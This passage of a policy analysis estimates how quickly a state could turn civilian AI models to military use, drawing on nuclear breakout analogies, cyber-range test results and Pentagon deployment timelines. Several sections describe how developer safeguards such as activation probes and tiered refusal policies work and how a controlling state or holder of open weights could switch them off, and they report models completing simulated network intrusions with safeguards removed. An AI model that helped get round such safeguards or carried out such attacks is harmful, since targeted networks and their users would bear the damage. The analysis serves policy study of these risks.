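*Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (Lincy and Milhollin 2025) estimates that enriching natural uranium to 60 percent takes over nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapon grade. A trained model is more like the 60 percent stock than like natural uranium, because the developer has finished training, the expensive part, for civilian reasons before anyone declares anything. The comparison fails in one respect, which is that nobody can tell from a model how much work an army still has to do, whereas physicists can calculate how much enrichment remains.

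Perfect copying also means that, after the first success, each further copy of a converted model requires only the chips and power to run it, while each further bomb requires roughly as much uranium as the first. Every new unit using the model still needs trained users and a network.

Chips are the best candidate for counting. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) noted that their supply chain is far more concentrated than uranium's, and argued that with substantial preparation inspectors could verify rules on very large training runs while imposing burdens that states accepted in the nuclear case. That is encouraging, but it concerns training, whereas a declaration of use is about what people do with a finished model. Baker found no nuclear precedent for checking the use of software, or any obvious equivalent of environmental sampling.

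Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also argues that AI is unlikely to leave physical traces like the radioactive samples that British and American weather aircraft collected on paper filters after the first Soviet nuclear test. Even with those samples, some senior American officials did not believe the result until they saw other intelligence. Detection delay therefore has to include the time it takes to convince a government as well as the time it takes to find the first evidence.

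### The case against the nuclear analogy

Researchers have drawn heavily on the nuclear example. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that take lessons for AI from it. Critics think the two technologies are too different. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) objects that AI is intangible, general-purpose software, so safeguards like those of the IAEA would not work. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, makes a fuller case based on three differences.

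One difference between AI and nuclear technology is that AI is more general. The most important geopolitical use of nuclear technology is the bomb, and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, whereas AI has uses in almost every sector, most of which will probably be commercial. A model therefore has no single breakout time, and an estimate of warning needs a separate one for each military use.

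AI also has no scarce input that a group of states can withhold from everyone else, as they can with plutonium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly moved advanced ones to China in large numbers, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. This is a serious objection to a plan for keeping AI out of other states' hands. It matters less here because the declaring state already has the model, though the rival does lose an easy way to check the declaration.

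The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on strategic value. A state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even an old, crude one changes its position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. The commentary allows that superintelligence might be an exception, but calls it an ambiguous and unproven concept. If the value does rise gradually, there is no obvious day on which to stop the clock.

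Käte Hamburger Kolleg's *Can Nuclear History Serve as a Laboratory* points out that most proliferation crises involved opposing views of where peaceful use ended and dangerous use began, and that states settled the thresholds through political, legal and technical negotiation. The dispute over significant quantities fits this account. But those negotiators were arguing about an amount of metal, and physics ruled out the lowest answers. Nobody has a comparable minimum for how much intelligence analysis is militarily useful.

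The critics mostly attack the idea of a non-proliferation regime for AI. Subtracting the time a rival needs to react from the time it takes to convert a model does not depend on such a regime. The critics do rule out an AI equivalent of the enrichment formula, which calculates breakout time from the number of machines. An AI estimate has to add up the times for individual steps and give the result as a range.

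### Where the clock stops

Intelligence analysis shows how much depends on the end point. One of Hickey's examples was a customer-support model that a state turns to this work, though he gave no durations, so the times below are assumptions. There are three plausible places to stop:

- **First military output.** An officer loads a batch of intercepted messages into the model and gets a usable summary. This might take a few hours.
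- **Routine use by a unit.** The model runs on a secure network and reads reports as they arrive, and the analysts know when to distrust it. Assume six weeks.
- **An effect large enough to alter a conflict.** Many units find targets, or see an attack coming, early enough to change what their commanders can do. Assume 26 weeks.

Let the rival need two weeks to become confident and four to respond.

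| End point | Breakout time | Warning margin |
|---|---|---|
| First military output | A few hours | About minus six weeks |
| Routine use by a unit | 6 weeks | Zero |
| Effect on a conflict | 26 weeks | Plus 20 weeks |

Every row has the same model, state and rival. Two analysts could agree on every fact about them and still disagree about whether the declaration gives any warning.

Nuclear analysts have also disagreed about where to stop the clock. The estimate for Iran, as in the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, covered the time needed to produce enough uranium for one bomb. The conflict-prevention organisation Crisis Group objected that one bomb is no deterrent. A state that wanted to test a bomb would need material for at least two, which doubles the estimate, and material for a small arsenal would increase it several times over.

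Gan's model has the same difficulty. If the leader observes a full 36-month pause while the follower cheats from the start, the follower passes the point where the leader stopped. But the leader then restarts and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. Whether the cheating was decisive depends on what the follower could do with a temporary lead, and Gan acknowledges that the physical part of his model does not settle this.

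A reasonable rule is to stop the clock at the earliest point where not having responded clearly leaves the rival worse off. A single summary of intercepted messages seldom meets that test. Routine use by a unit might meet it if war is close, but otherwise the point probably comes later. In a cyberattack, the first successful output may itself do the harm, so the three end points can come at almost the same time.

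### Where the clock starts

If a model serves only civilian customers, all the work of converting it to military use still has to be done. If the same company also has a military contract, some of that work is probably done, because the contract may already have produced cleared staff, an approved network and legal terms. If the armed forces already run the model on their own networks, there may be no conversion work left.

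The United States had moved a long way towards the last of these by early 2026. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War (until 2025 the Department of Defense), had announced GenAI.mil, a website that gives the department's staff a version of Google's Gemini. Defense One (2026) reported his announcement that Grok, the model from Elon Musk's AI company, would be available on Pentagon networks, including classified ones. This was a plan, and *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano) describes it as one.

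Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) explains that the department's new AI strategy also set a target, not a measured time, of deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release. The same strategy (Department of War, 2026) gave the armed services 30 days to hand over catalogues of their data and how to access it, at every classification level. Hegseth had complained that too much of the data was stuck in separate systems. Although the cataloguing was public, it reduces the work left for a later conversion just as secret preparation would.

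The starting point, like the end point, has to be set separately for each military use. A declaration that hospitals use a model would remain true if soldiers used it as well. For the tasks the soldiers already give it, breakout time is no longer a useful measure, and a rival would do better to ask how soon they receive each new version. Other tasks may still need work, as when headquarters staff use a model to draft memos but officers would not yet trust it to pick targets.

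### Two ways to get the end point wrong

An end point can be so low that breakout time is zero by definition. In *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero*, Albright and Burkhard (2022) reached that figure because Iran had enough 60 percent enriched uranium to be sure of making a nuclear explosive of some kind. The figure was defensible as a statement about material, but it could not fall any further. By May 2025, Lincy and Milhollin calculated that the 60 percent stock would supply up to eight warheads after more enrichment, yet breakout time under the 2022 definition was still zero. The same problem arises for AI if an analyst stops the clock at the first military output. By that measure, every state with access to a capable chatbot has already broken out, and only giving up the model would change the result.

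The opposite error is to set the end point so late that every declaration looks safe. Albright thought Iran would need two years to rebuild a complex that could produce warheads for missiles. A government that planned around those two years could face a crude bomb after six months. An analyst of AI makes the same mistake by stopping the clock only when a model has visibly changed the course of a war. The end point is too late if the estimated warning time stays long even for armed forces that use the model every day, or if the rival would suffer the damage before the clock stopped.

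The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* observes that every country has a breakout timeline. The figure is therefore useful mainly for telling cases apart. One way to test an end point is to apply it to two states, one that uses a model only in hospitals and one whose analysts already run it on classified networks. If both timelines come out at zero, or both comfortably long, the choice of end point has determined the result regardless of how the states differ.

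## How long it takes to redirect a model and its computing capacity

Repurposing latency, the software part of breakout time, depends on what the state has to change. For some tasks, it only has to lift a restriction on which requests the model will answer, while others need new software around the model, further training, or more chips. The estimates below assume the state already controls the developer and its data centres. They exclude the time needed afterwards for military networks, testing and users.

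| Change | Time | What it can supply | What it cannot supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions or looser safeguards | Minutes to a day | Skills the model already has | Knowledge that neither the model nor its user has |
| Moving chips from civilian customers | Minutes to hours | More copies working at once | Better copies |
| New scaffolding | Hours to a few weeks | Tools, memory and links to other software | Skills the model lacks |
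| Fine-tuning | Days to a few months | Better results on one kind of task or data | Examples the state has never collected |
| A new large training run | Several months | A more capable model overall | Anything in time for a sudden crisis |

These are rough judgments. The upper ends of the ranges for scaffolding and fine-tuning mostly reflect human work, such as collecting examples and building simulations, and depend little on the number of chips.

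### Instructions and access policy

The quickest way to redirect a model is to type a different instruction. An officer could paste a supply manual into a commercial chatbot and ask for a convoy schedule within minutes, without changing the model's weights. The result would still be limited by the model's existing ability to work with that manual.

Better prompting may not improve a capable model's results much. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results from ExploitBench, a test that uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model tries to turn each flaw into a working attack, and automatic checks award up to 16 flags for progress. Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80 flags when it worked undisturbed and 12.61 when the test software prompted it to keep trying each time it stopped early. Encouragement is the least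 informative kind of prompt, though, so a hint from an expert might add more.

Access policy can make a larger difference. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic introduced in September 2026, have the same weights. Fable is available to the general public, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to people and organisations Anthropic has vetted. When a Fable user sends a request, a small program called a probe reads the model's internal activity and passes anything related to cyber work to a separate AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. If the request is blocked, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most of Anthropic's services. All of Anthropic's tests of cyber ability consistently triggered these filters, so Fable performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks.

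A rival who tested the public model to judge its usefulness for cyberattacks would be measuring Opus 4.8 rather than the newer Mythos weights. With the safeguards off, those weights produced working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts against flaws in an old version of Firefox, compared with 131 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 under the same conditions. The test left out some of Firefox's defences, so the result does not mean that Mythos can break into almost any browser.

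Anthropic ran these tests itself before release, so an unguarded version was already working inside the company. Training also teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and switching off a filter does not undo that. But during training Anthropic also has a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. In a test of running a simulated influence campaign, this version scored in the range linked to a higher tier of manipulation risk. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated and the test had apparently become too easy to measure the model's limits. The test at least shows that developers can have an unrestricted version available as part of ordinary safety work.

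A state that controls a model's developer can tell it which version to run, so the state does not need to defeat any safeguards. Anyone who holds the weights of an open model can also remove its safeguards cheaply.

OpenAI sorts its customers more finely. Its cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, has two levels of approval for reduced refusals, meaning that the model turns down fewer security requests. Daybreak Blue is for everyday defensive work such as analysing malicious software, and Daybreak Red is for advanced, authorised attempts to break into systems. These were the terms for four of its models at the end of November 2026, according to OpenAI:

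| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard, unless the organisation also has Red | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

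A user of OpenAI's coding app turns on a switch, which is off by default, before sending a request. OpenAI must first approve the user's organisation, and the organisation's administrator must enable the feature. Governments can apply, and the terms allow only authorised defensive work. Some safeguards remain even at the Red level.

Approval takes much longer than the switch. OpenAI checks who the applicant is, what the work is for and how risky it looks. Before GPT-6 Astra's launch in September, OpenAI planned to open the model's advanced cyber work to a group of testers and then to Daybreak Blue. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would widen access once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration", and that OpenAI declined to name the first organisations. Nearly three months later, Blue approval alone still did not reduce Astra's refusals. The delay came from the company's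 caution about its customers. A government that could give the company orders might skip both the checks and the delay. If the company again withheld the names, outsiders would not learn who had the less restricted version.

A private developer might resist an order to redirect its model. Its lawyers could contest the order and its engineers could refuse or resign, which might delay the change for weeks in a country with independent courts. The delay would give rivals warning, but it depends on the country's politics, and a state that had arranged the company's cooperation in advance would not face it.

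### Scaffolding

Engineers often call a model's scaffolding its harness. Changes to the harness alone can affect performance a great deal.

The clearest recent example is a test by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs benchmarks meant to track progress towards human-level AI. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reports that the model's best score was 62.7 percent under one harness and 99.9 percent under another, with both scores published on the same day.

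Astra played the same games with the same weights under two harnesses. Under ARC Prize's standard harness, which treats every company's models alike, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness used features that OpenAI had designed for its own models, which kept Astra's private reasoning between requests and condensed the game record when it grew long. Astra scored at least 96.7 percent at every level of reasoning effort with the Provider Adapter, compared with 17.5 to 62.7 percent under the standard harness. The Provider Adapter runs were also more than three times as fast, and they used about half as many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) on games that Astra solved both ways.

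OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders traced GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When they turned on two settings that OpenAI's products already used, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. They estimated that the average human tester scored 48 percent. OpenAI had an interest in the higher number, but a later test of Astra by ARC Prize, which owns the benchmark, supports the finding.

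Neither report gives the hours of engineering behind the gain. The settings restored ability that a deliberately plain harness had held back, so the result does not show that a few days of work on a harness can nearly double what any model does. A company that sells a coding assistant already gives its customers the better harness, so a state that took over the product would start with the gain and could not get it again.

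Models can also build some of the scaffolding. In another ARC Prize test, Astra could run its own code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict the patrols, and it checked its predictions against what happened. If this carries over to other work, connecting a model to an unfamiliar planning tool might take engineers days instead of weeks. The upper end of the scaffolding estimate allows for older, poorly documented software, which is common in armed forces.

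However, puzzles are weak evidence about military tasks. The same move in an ARC-AGI-3 game always has the same effect, each game has a definite end, and ARC Prize says the benchmark does not represent the complexity of the real world. A military planner works with reports that may be late or false, against an opponent who is trying to spoil the plan, and may never learn whether a different plan would have worked better. The test is good evidence that memory matters over long tasks, but almost no evidence about whether Astra could plan a campaign.

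### The simulated network attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has evidence much closer to a military use. Its test "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 computers in four sections. An attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to stealing data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

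Little of the models' success in this test came from special scaffolding. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), AISI used a standard agent that reasons, acts and reads the result in a simple loop. It also used Kali Linux, a widely available collection of security tools, and some additional cyber tools. A state could assemble something similar in a day or so.

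| Simulated network | Published | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
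| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. Because that network had no active defenders and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target.

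Zero Energy was meant to be harder. It has stronger security controls and, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), no deliberately planted route in. The agents had to find their own way to take control of the network's research section. They formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would crack it. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

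Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the many caveats AISI attached to its results. The models ran without their cyber safeguards. The network had automatic protection on its machines but no security team watching it, one important Windows defence was off, and the software lacked the latest patches. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could skip part of the break-in. But AISI thinks better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could have improved the models' results.

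The lack of defenders probably matters most. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), which used other simulated networks, AI attackers succeeded in 41 to 100 percent of cases when unopposed and in 0 to 55 percent when AI agents defended the network. In one scenario, a defending agent kept the attacker out of all 15 machines. The same study found that model capability affected success more than anything else that varied.

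Repurposing latency for this one use is therefore close to zero. A state with a model of Astra's ability could remove the restrictions, attach ordinary tools and begin an attack the same day. Finding a way into a particular target while its defenders respond might take far longer, but that time isn't part of converting the model.

### Fine-tuning

Other military tasks may require changes to the weights. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argued that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside the range of their training data, and that this is why commercial laboratories were working with armed forces to fine-tune models on military data. The first claim looks too strong after results from 2026, when Astra worked out unfamiliar games and AISI saw models devise new techniques against Zero Energy. But games described in text and attacks on computer networks are close to programming,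 which developers train their models on most intensively. The argument remains persuasive for tasks that involve sonar recordings and radar returns, which are not close to programming.

Military versions of commercial models have existed since at least 2024, when it emerged that Chinese researchers with links to the People's Liberation Army had adapted an early version of Llama, Meta's open model, into a question-answering tool called ChatBIT. At about the same time, the American company Scale AI announced Defense Llama, a version of Llama for national security staff. Both started from much weaker models than Astra, so they are better evidence that armed forces want such versions than of how long it would take to make one now.

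The chip time can be estimated with a standard approximation:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens of training text

This estimate assumes a model that uses 200 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, for each token, and a military collection of one billion tokens, equivalent to several thousand long books. Training the model on that collection would take 6 × 200 billion × 1 billion, or 1.2 × 10²¹, operations. A modern chip might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the job would need about 830 chip-hours, or 50 minutes on a thousand chips. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, it would cost about $2,500. Twenty trial runs would take less than a day and cost about $50,000. Even if the assumptions were wrong by a factor of ten, chips would not be the main obstacle.

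Preparing the examples is likely to take longer. Suppose a state wants its model to recognise missile launchers in satellite pictures and needs 50,000 pictures with the launchers marked. If each takes an analyst two minutes, the work takes nearly 1,700 hours, or about five days for forty analysts. Checking every picture a second time would double that. This assumes the pictures already exist and the analysts can get access to them.

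Models learn some skills through reinforcement learning instead of from examples. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever worked. This costs far more than training on examples. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt on Zero Energy cost $168, enough to rent one chip for 56 hours at $3 an hour. Ten thousand such attempts would take 1,000 chips a little over three weeks, not counting the work of updating the weights. The state would also need simulated networks for the model to practise on. If one realistic network took AISI five months to build, a varied set could take longer than the training, though a state with many engineers, or with models that write the simulations, could be quicker.

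It is hard to say how much specialisation adds. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, which Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes as a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol for vetted defenders. On ExploitBench, OpenAI found that the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced refusals outperformed a second model, apparently GPT-5.6-Cyber, and used fewer tokens. The gap narrowed when both had twice as many turns. If the second model was GPT-5.6-Cyber, reducing refusals mattered more than specialisation in this case, but one benchmark is weak evidence.

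AISI's results for Mythos Preview suggest that further training can matter more. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 a month earlier. With so few attempts, the difference could be luck. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial network, which the earlier version had never finished. AISI did not describe what Anthropic had changed, so these results are evidence that a model can improve noticeably between releases, but only a rough measure of how quickly.

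Fine-tuning fails when suitable data does not exist. A navy that has never recorded a rival's new submarine cannot train a model on the submarine's sound, however many chips it has. It could simulate the sound, but the model would then learn the navy's guesses. Peacetime radio traffic and troop movements may likewise be a poor guide to what a rival does once fighting starts. For high-level planning, there may be no right answers to learn from, since nobody has records of thousands of comparable wars in which only the plan differed.

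Commercial models learn from large amounts of personal information, some scraped from the internet and some bought from data brokers. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that this already links civilian models to surveillance and target lists, without any military data. They do not measure how useful the information would be to an intelligence service, but their argument is a good reason not to assume that every intelligence task starts with months of data collection.

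They also note that narrow models built for one military purpose can be more effective than general ones. An army that only wants to spot tanks might train a small model to do that and leave the general model in use at hospitals. A declaration about the general model would then be accurate but give rivals no warning, because the army would not have converted it.

### Moving chips to other work

The chips that serve a model to civilian customers already hold its weights in memory. The operator can redirect them to military users by changing how scheduling software assigns requests. This takes seconds if the military users want the same version of the model, and perhaps minutes to hours if the chips must load a different version.

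Suppose a company uses 100,000 chips to serve civilian customers, and the state takes 1 percent of them, or 1,000 chips, for attacks like the one on Zero Energy. According to Help Net Security, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in that attack used 73.1 million tokens in 15.4 hours, or about 1,300 tokens a second for each agent. The number of agents the 1,000 chips could run depends on how many tokens a second each chip can handle, and the table assumes values for this.

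| Tokens per chip per second | Chips per agent | Agents on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.6 | About 380 |
| 2,000 | 0.66 | About 1,500 |
| 10,000 | 0.13 | About 7,600 |

The range is wide because an agent rereads much of its own record as it works, and with stored results, rereading takes far less computation than writing. The published figures do not show how much of the 73.1 million was rereading.

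As a check on price, $168 over 15.4 hours is about $11 an hour. If a chip costs $3 an hour to run and OpenAI does not sell at a loss, each agent uses at most 3.6 chips. The 1,000 chips would then run at least 275 agents at once and complete about 430 attacks of this length a day. For comparison, nearly 700 agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. A few hundred agents is therefore a cautious estimate, and already a large number for an operation against a small set of targets.

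The choice of model affects the number of attacks completed as much as the number of chips does. GPT-6 Astra's median attack cost $429, so the same 1,000 chips would complete about 170 a day. Switching to GPT-6.2 Astra would multiply that by two and a half with no new hardware. Cheaper models widen the range further. The Decoder reported that a test of 100 million tokens cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. Open models were about seven months behind the leading closed ones on The Last Ones, so a state could choose between a smaller number of capable agents and many more weaker ones.

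Whether customers would notice the loss of 1 percent of a fleet's computing capacity depends on how busy the fleet is. In the simplest model of a queue, the average delay is proportional to 1 / (capacity − demand). If capacity is 100 and demand is 80, losing one unit of capacity cuts spare capacity from 20 to 19, and delays rise by about 5 percent. If demand is 95, spare capacity falls from 5 to 4 and delays rise by 25 percent. If demand is 99, no spare capacity is left and the queue keeps growing. Large fleets cope better than this model suggests because a request can go to any free machine, and demand also falls at night. The operator could also take the chips from its own research or slow down service for free users. Customers would therefore probably not notice the loss unless the fleet was already almost full, and even then they could not distinguish it from an ordinary busy day.

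### A new training run

Training a large model from the beginning takes much longer. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and Khlaaf and colleagues noted in 2024 that almost no existing model passed it. If a new leading model needs five times as many operations, the whole fleet of 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would take about 145 days to train it, provided the links between the chips were fast enough. The 1,000 chips that could run hundreds of agents by the afternoon would take about forty years.

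A state that secretly began such a training run after deciding to break out would have to take most of the fleet away from customers for months, and they would certainly notice. But it has little reason to do this when the developer trains new models anyway. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was in use in July 2026, never solved Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched as a general product in September, solved it in every run it completed. A state whose hospitals and software firms moved to the new release would have acquired that ability within about two months, with no conversion for a rival to detect.

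## How long it takes to put a redirected model into military service

An army with a model that can analyse intelligence still has to give it access to secret reports, and officers have to learn when to believe its answers. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security figures for OpenAI and report in *AI and International Security* that the interviewees often described adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told them that AI's effect on the military depends less on the technology than on "the assimilation process". OpenAI sells to armed forces, so it has some interest in this diagnosis, but others have reached it too. Hickey listed much the same obstacles in 2024 and expected them to fall.

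Fielding can involve eight steps, though few uses need all of them.

| Step | What it involves | In advance? | In a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network access | Installing the model, and chips to run it, on a closed military network | Yes | Hard to skip if the data is secret |
| Security authorisation | An official accepts the risk of running the software | Yes, for the platform | Commanders can waive much of it |
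| Military data | Finding records, cleaning them and granting access | Yes, under cover of ordinary software work | Staff can gather the most urgent records |
| Links to sensors and command systems | Writing and checking the connections | Yes, with an older model | Staff can move files by hand, slowly |
| Testing | Measuring errors on realistic cases | Partly, since each model errs differently | Possible to skip, at a risk |
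| Training | Teaching people to use the model and to doubt it | Yes, with an older model | Users learn on the job |
| Legal review | Checking the use against the laws of war and the supplier's contract | Yes, for a whole class of uses | Lawyers can hurry |
| New hardware | Building and installing chips, radios or weapons | Yes, at great cost | Seldom possible to skip |

The last two columns are judgments, and some of the steps can overlap.

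### From Project Maven to the first classified chatbots

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to find vehicles, people and other objects in drone video, because analysts could not keep up with the footage. Units in the field first used the software that December, about eight months later. The models were narrow, so the team had to collect and label pictures of each kind of object before training could start. A general-purpose model might have saved some of that work, but the units would still have needed the video feed, somewhere to display the results and analysts who knew how to use them.

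Commanders took far longer to rely on Maven in combat. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg in February 2024 that Maven had helped to identify targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. Her command had practised with it for about a year before the Middle East crisis of October 2023, which allowed it to move to real operations quickly and with little trouble when the crisis began.

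Users of a secret network cannot reach a company's ordinary chatbot service because the network has no connection to the internet. In May 2024, more than a year after the public began using OpenAI's GPT-4, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had put a version of the model on an isolated cloud for American intelligence agencies. The work had taken 18 months and included overhauling a supercomputer in Iowa. The agencies still had to test and accredit the result.

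Anthropic got its model, Claude, onto classified networks through Palantir, a data-software company that already ran systems there. The American government and military had used Anthropic's tools since 2024, according to an October 2026 BBC report carried in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Anthropic was the first advanced AI company to get its tools into classified work. In February 2026, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* described Claude as still the only advanced AI model on the military's classified systems. Palantir's earlier work spared Anthropic much of the first step in the table, though a company without such a partner might have needed closer to Microsoft's 18 months.

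Physical equipment can take even longer. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within 18 to 24 months, but by the end of that period it reportedly had only hundreds. A new model could improve the software of drones a state already owns, if their chips can run it, but someone would still have to build any drones the state lacks.

### GenAI.mil

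The Pentagon opened its GenAI.mil website on 9 December 2025, with Gemini as its only model. The launch was so abrupt that at least one army office wondered whether hackers had created the pop-up advertising it, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*. The site had 1.1 million users within two months (Breaking Defense, 2026) and 1.7 million by the end of August.

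These figures show how quickly an armed force can give people access to AI, but they show less about military use than they appear to. In June, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that 1.5 million people were using AI every day, compared with 80,000 AI users in December, according to DefenseScoop (2026). But a Department of War notice from about the same time reported tens of millions of prompts from 1.6 million people over six months. Each person sent at most about sixty prompts on average, so many of them must have used AI only occasionally.

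Much of the work was also routine office work. A person familiar with uses at OpenAI told Quiroz-Gutierrez that most military work is unclassified, and that a lot of it is paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* reports that the department had not disclosed error rates or any other assessment of the results' quality.

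The military version can also be much less useful than the civilian one. One American official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that twenty minutes with Claude at home got as much done as four hours on government systems. The official could not connect GenAI.mil to an inbox or other software, or build agents with it. But the department claims that staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents there, and its trainers were teaching sailors to build them in July. The department may count simple custom chatbots as agents, or access may vary between offices. In either case, a rival could not infer from the model's presence on the network that staff could use its full capabilities.

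Adding a second supplier to GenAI.mil took longer than opening the site to a million people. The Department of War signed contracts with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in the summer of 2025, as DefenseScoop reported. In December officials said that other companies' models would soon follow Gemini. The department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* announced the addition of ChatGPT in February 2026. According to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, staff could use ChatGPT and Grok from 31 August, nearly seven months after the ChatGPT announcement, even though the platform was already running. Google's model therefore took about five months from contract to use on GenAI.mil, and OpenAI's about fourteen.

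All three products ran on GenAI.mil at Impact Level 5, the department's category for sensitive but unclassified information. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) explains that Level 6 covers material up to secret and Level 7 covers more restricted data. On 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on networks at both levels. In June the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) described this as placing advanced AI "directly in the hands of our warfighters". But in July *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, still described the integration as planned and criticized the department for not telling Congress how it used such tools. A rival who dated the new capability from the May announcement might have been months too early.

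### Removing delays by order

In a strategy issued on 9 January 2026, the Department of War tried to shorten nearly every step. It set a target of making models available within 30 days of public release. ChatGPT took far longer to reach GenAI.mil, but it was a new supplier's first installation, and the target may be more realistic for updates. User counts do not show which version people are using, so they cannot be used to check whether updates meet the target.

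The strategy also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth, who signed the strategy, listed security authorisations, testing and certification among the barriers that held projects back, and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". Monthly meetings are still slow in a crisis, but the department can work out which of its own rules to waive before a war begins.

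Access to data has been harder to speed up. The department first ordered its components to catalogue their data in May 2021, more than four and a half years before Hegseth set his 30-day deadline for the catalogues. He also required anyone who refused a request for data from the department's AI office to justify the refusal within seven days. These deadlines may work, but a catalogue only lists where the records are and how to access them. Someone still has to check that the records use the same name for the same unit or place.

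Even the strategy's showpiece projects had six months to hold a first demonstration with users. One of them, Agent Network, was to use AI agents in managing battles, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. The department was unusually impatient and already had the models, so the six-month deadline is some evidence that its leaders did not expect complicated uses to be ready in days.

States that joined a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions must check whether a new weapon would break international law. The United States did not join but reviews its weapons under its own rules. Governments seldom publish how long these legal reviews take, so any figure would be a guess. A chatbot that summarises reports may not count as a weapon, whereas software that chooses targets raises harder legal questions.

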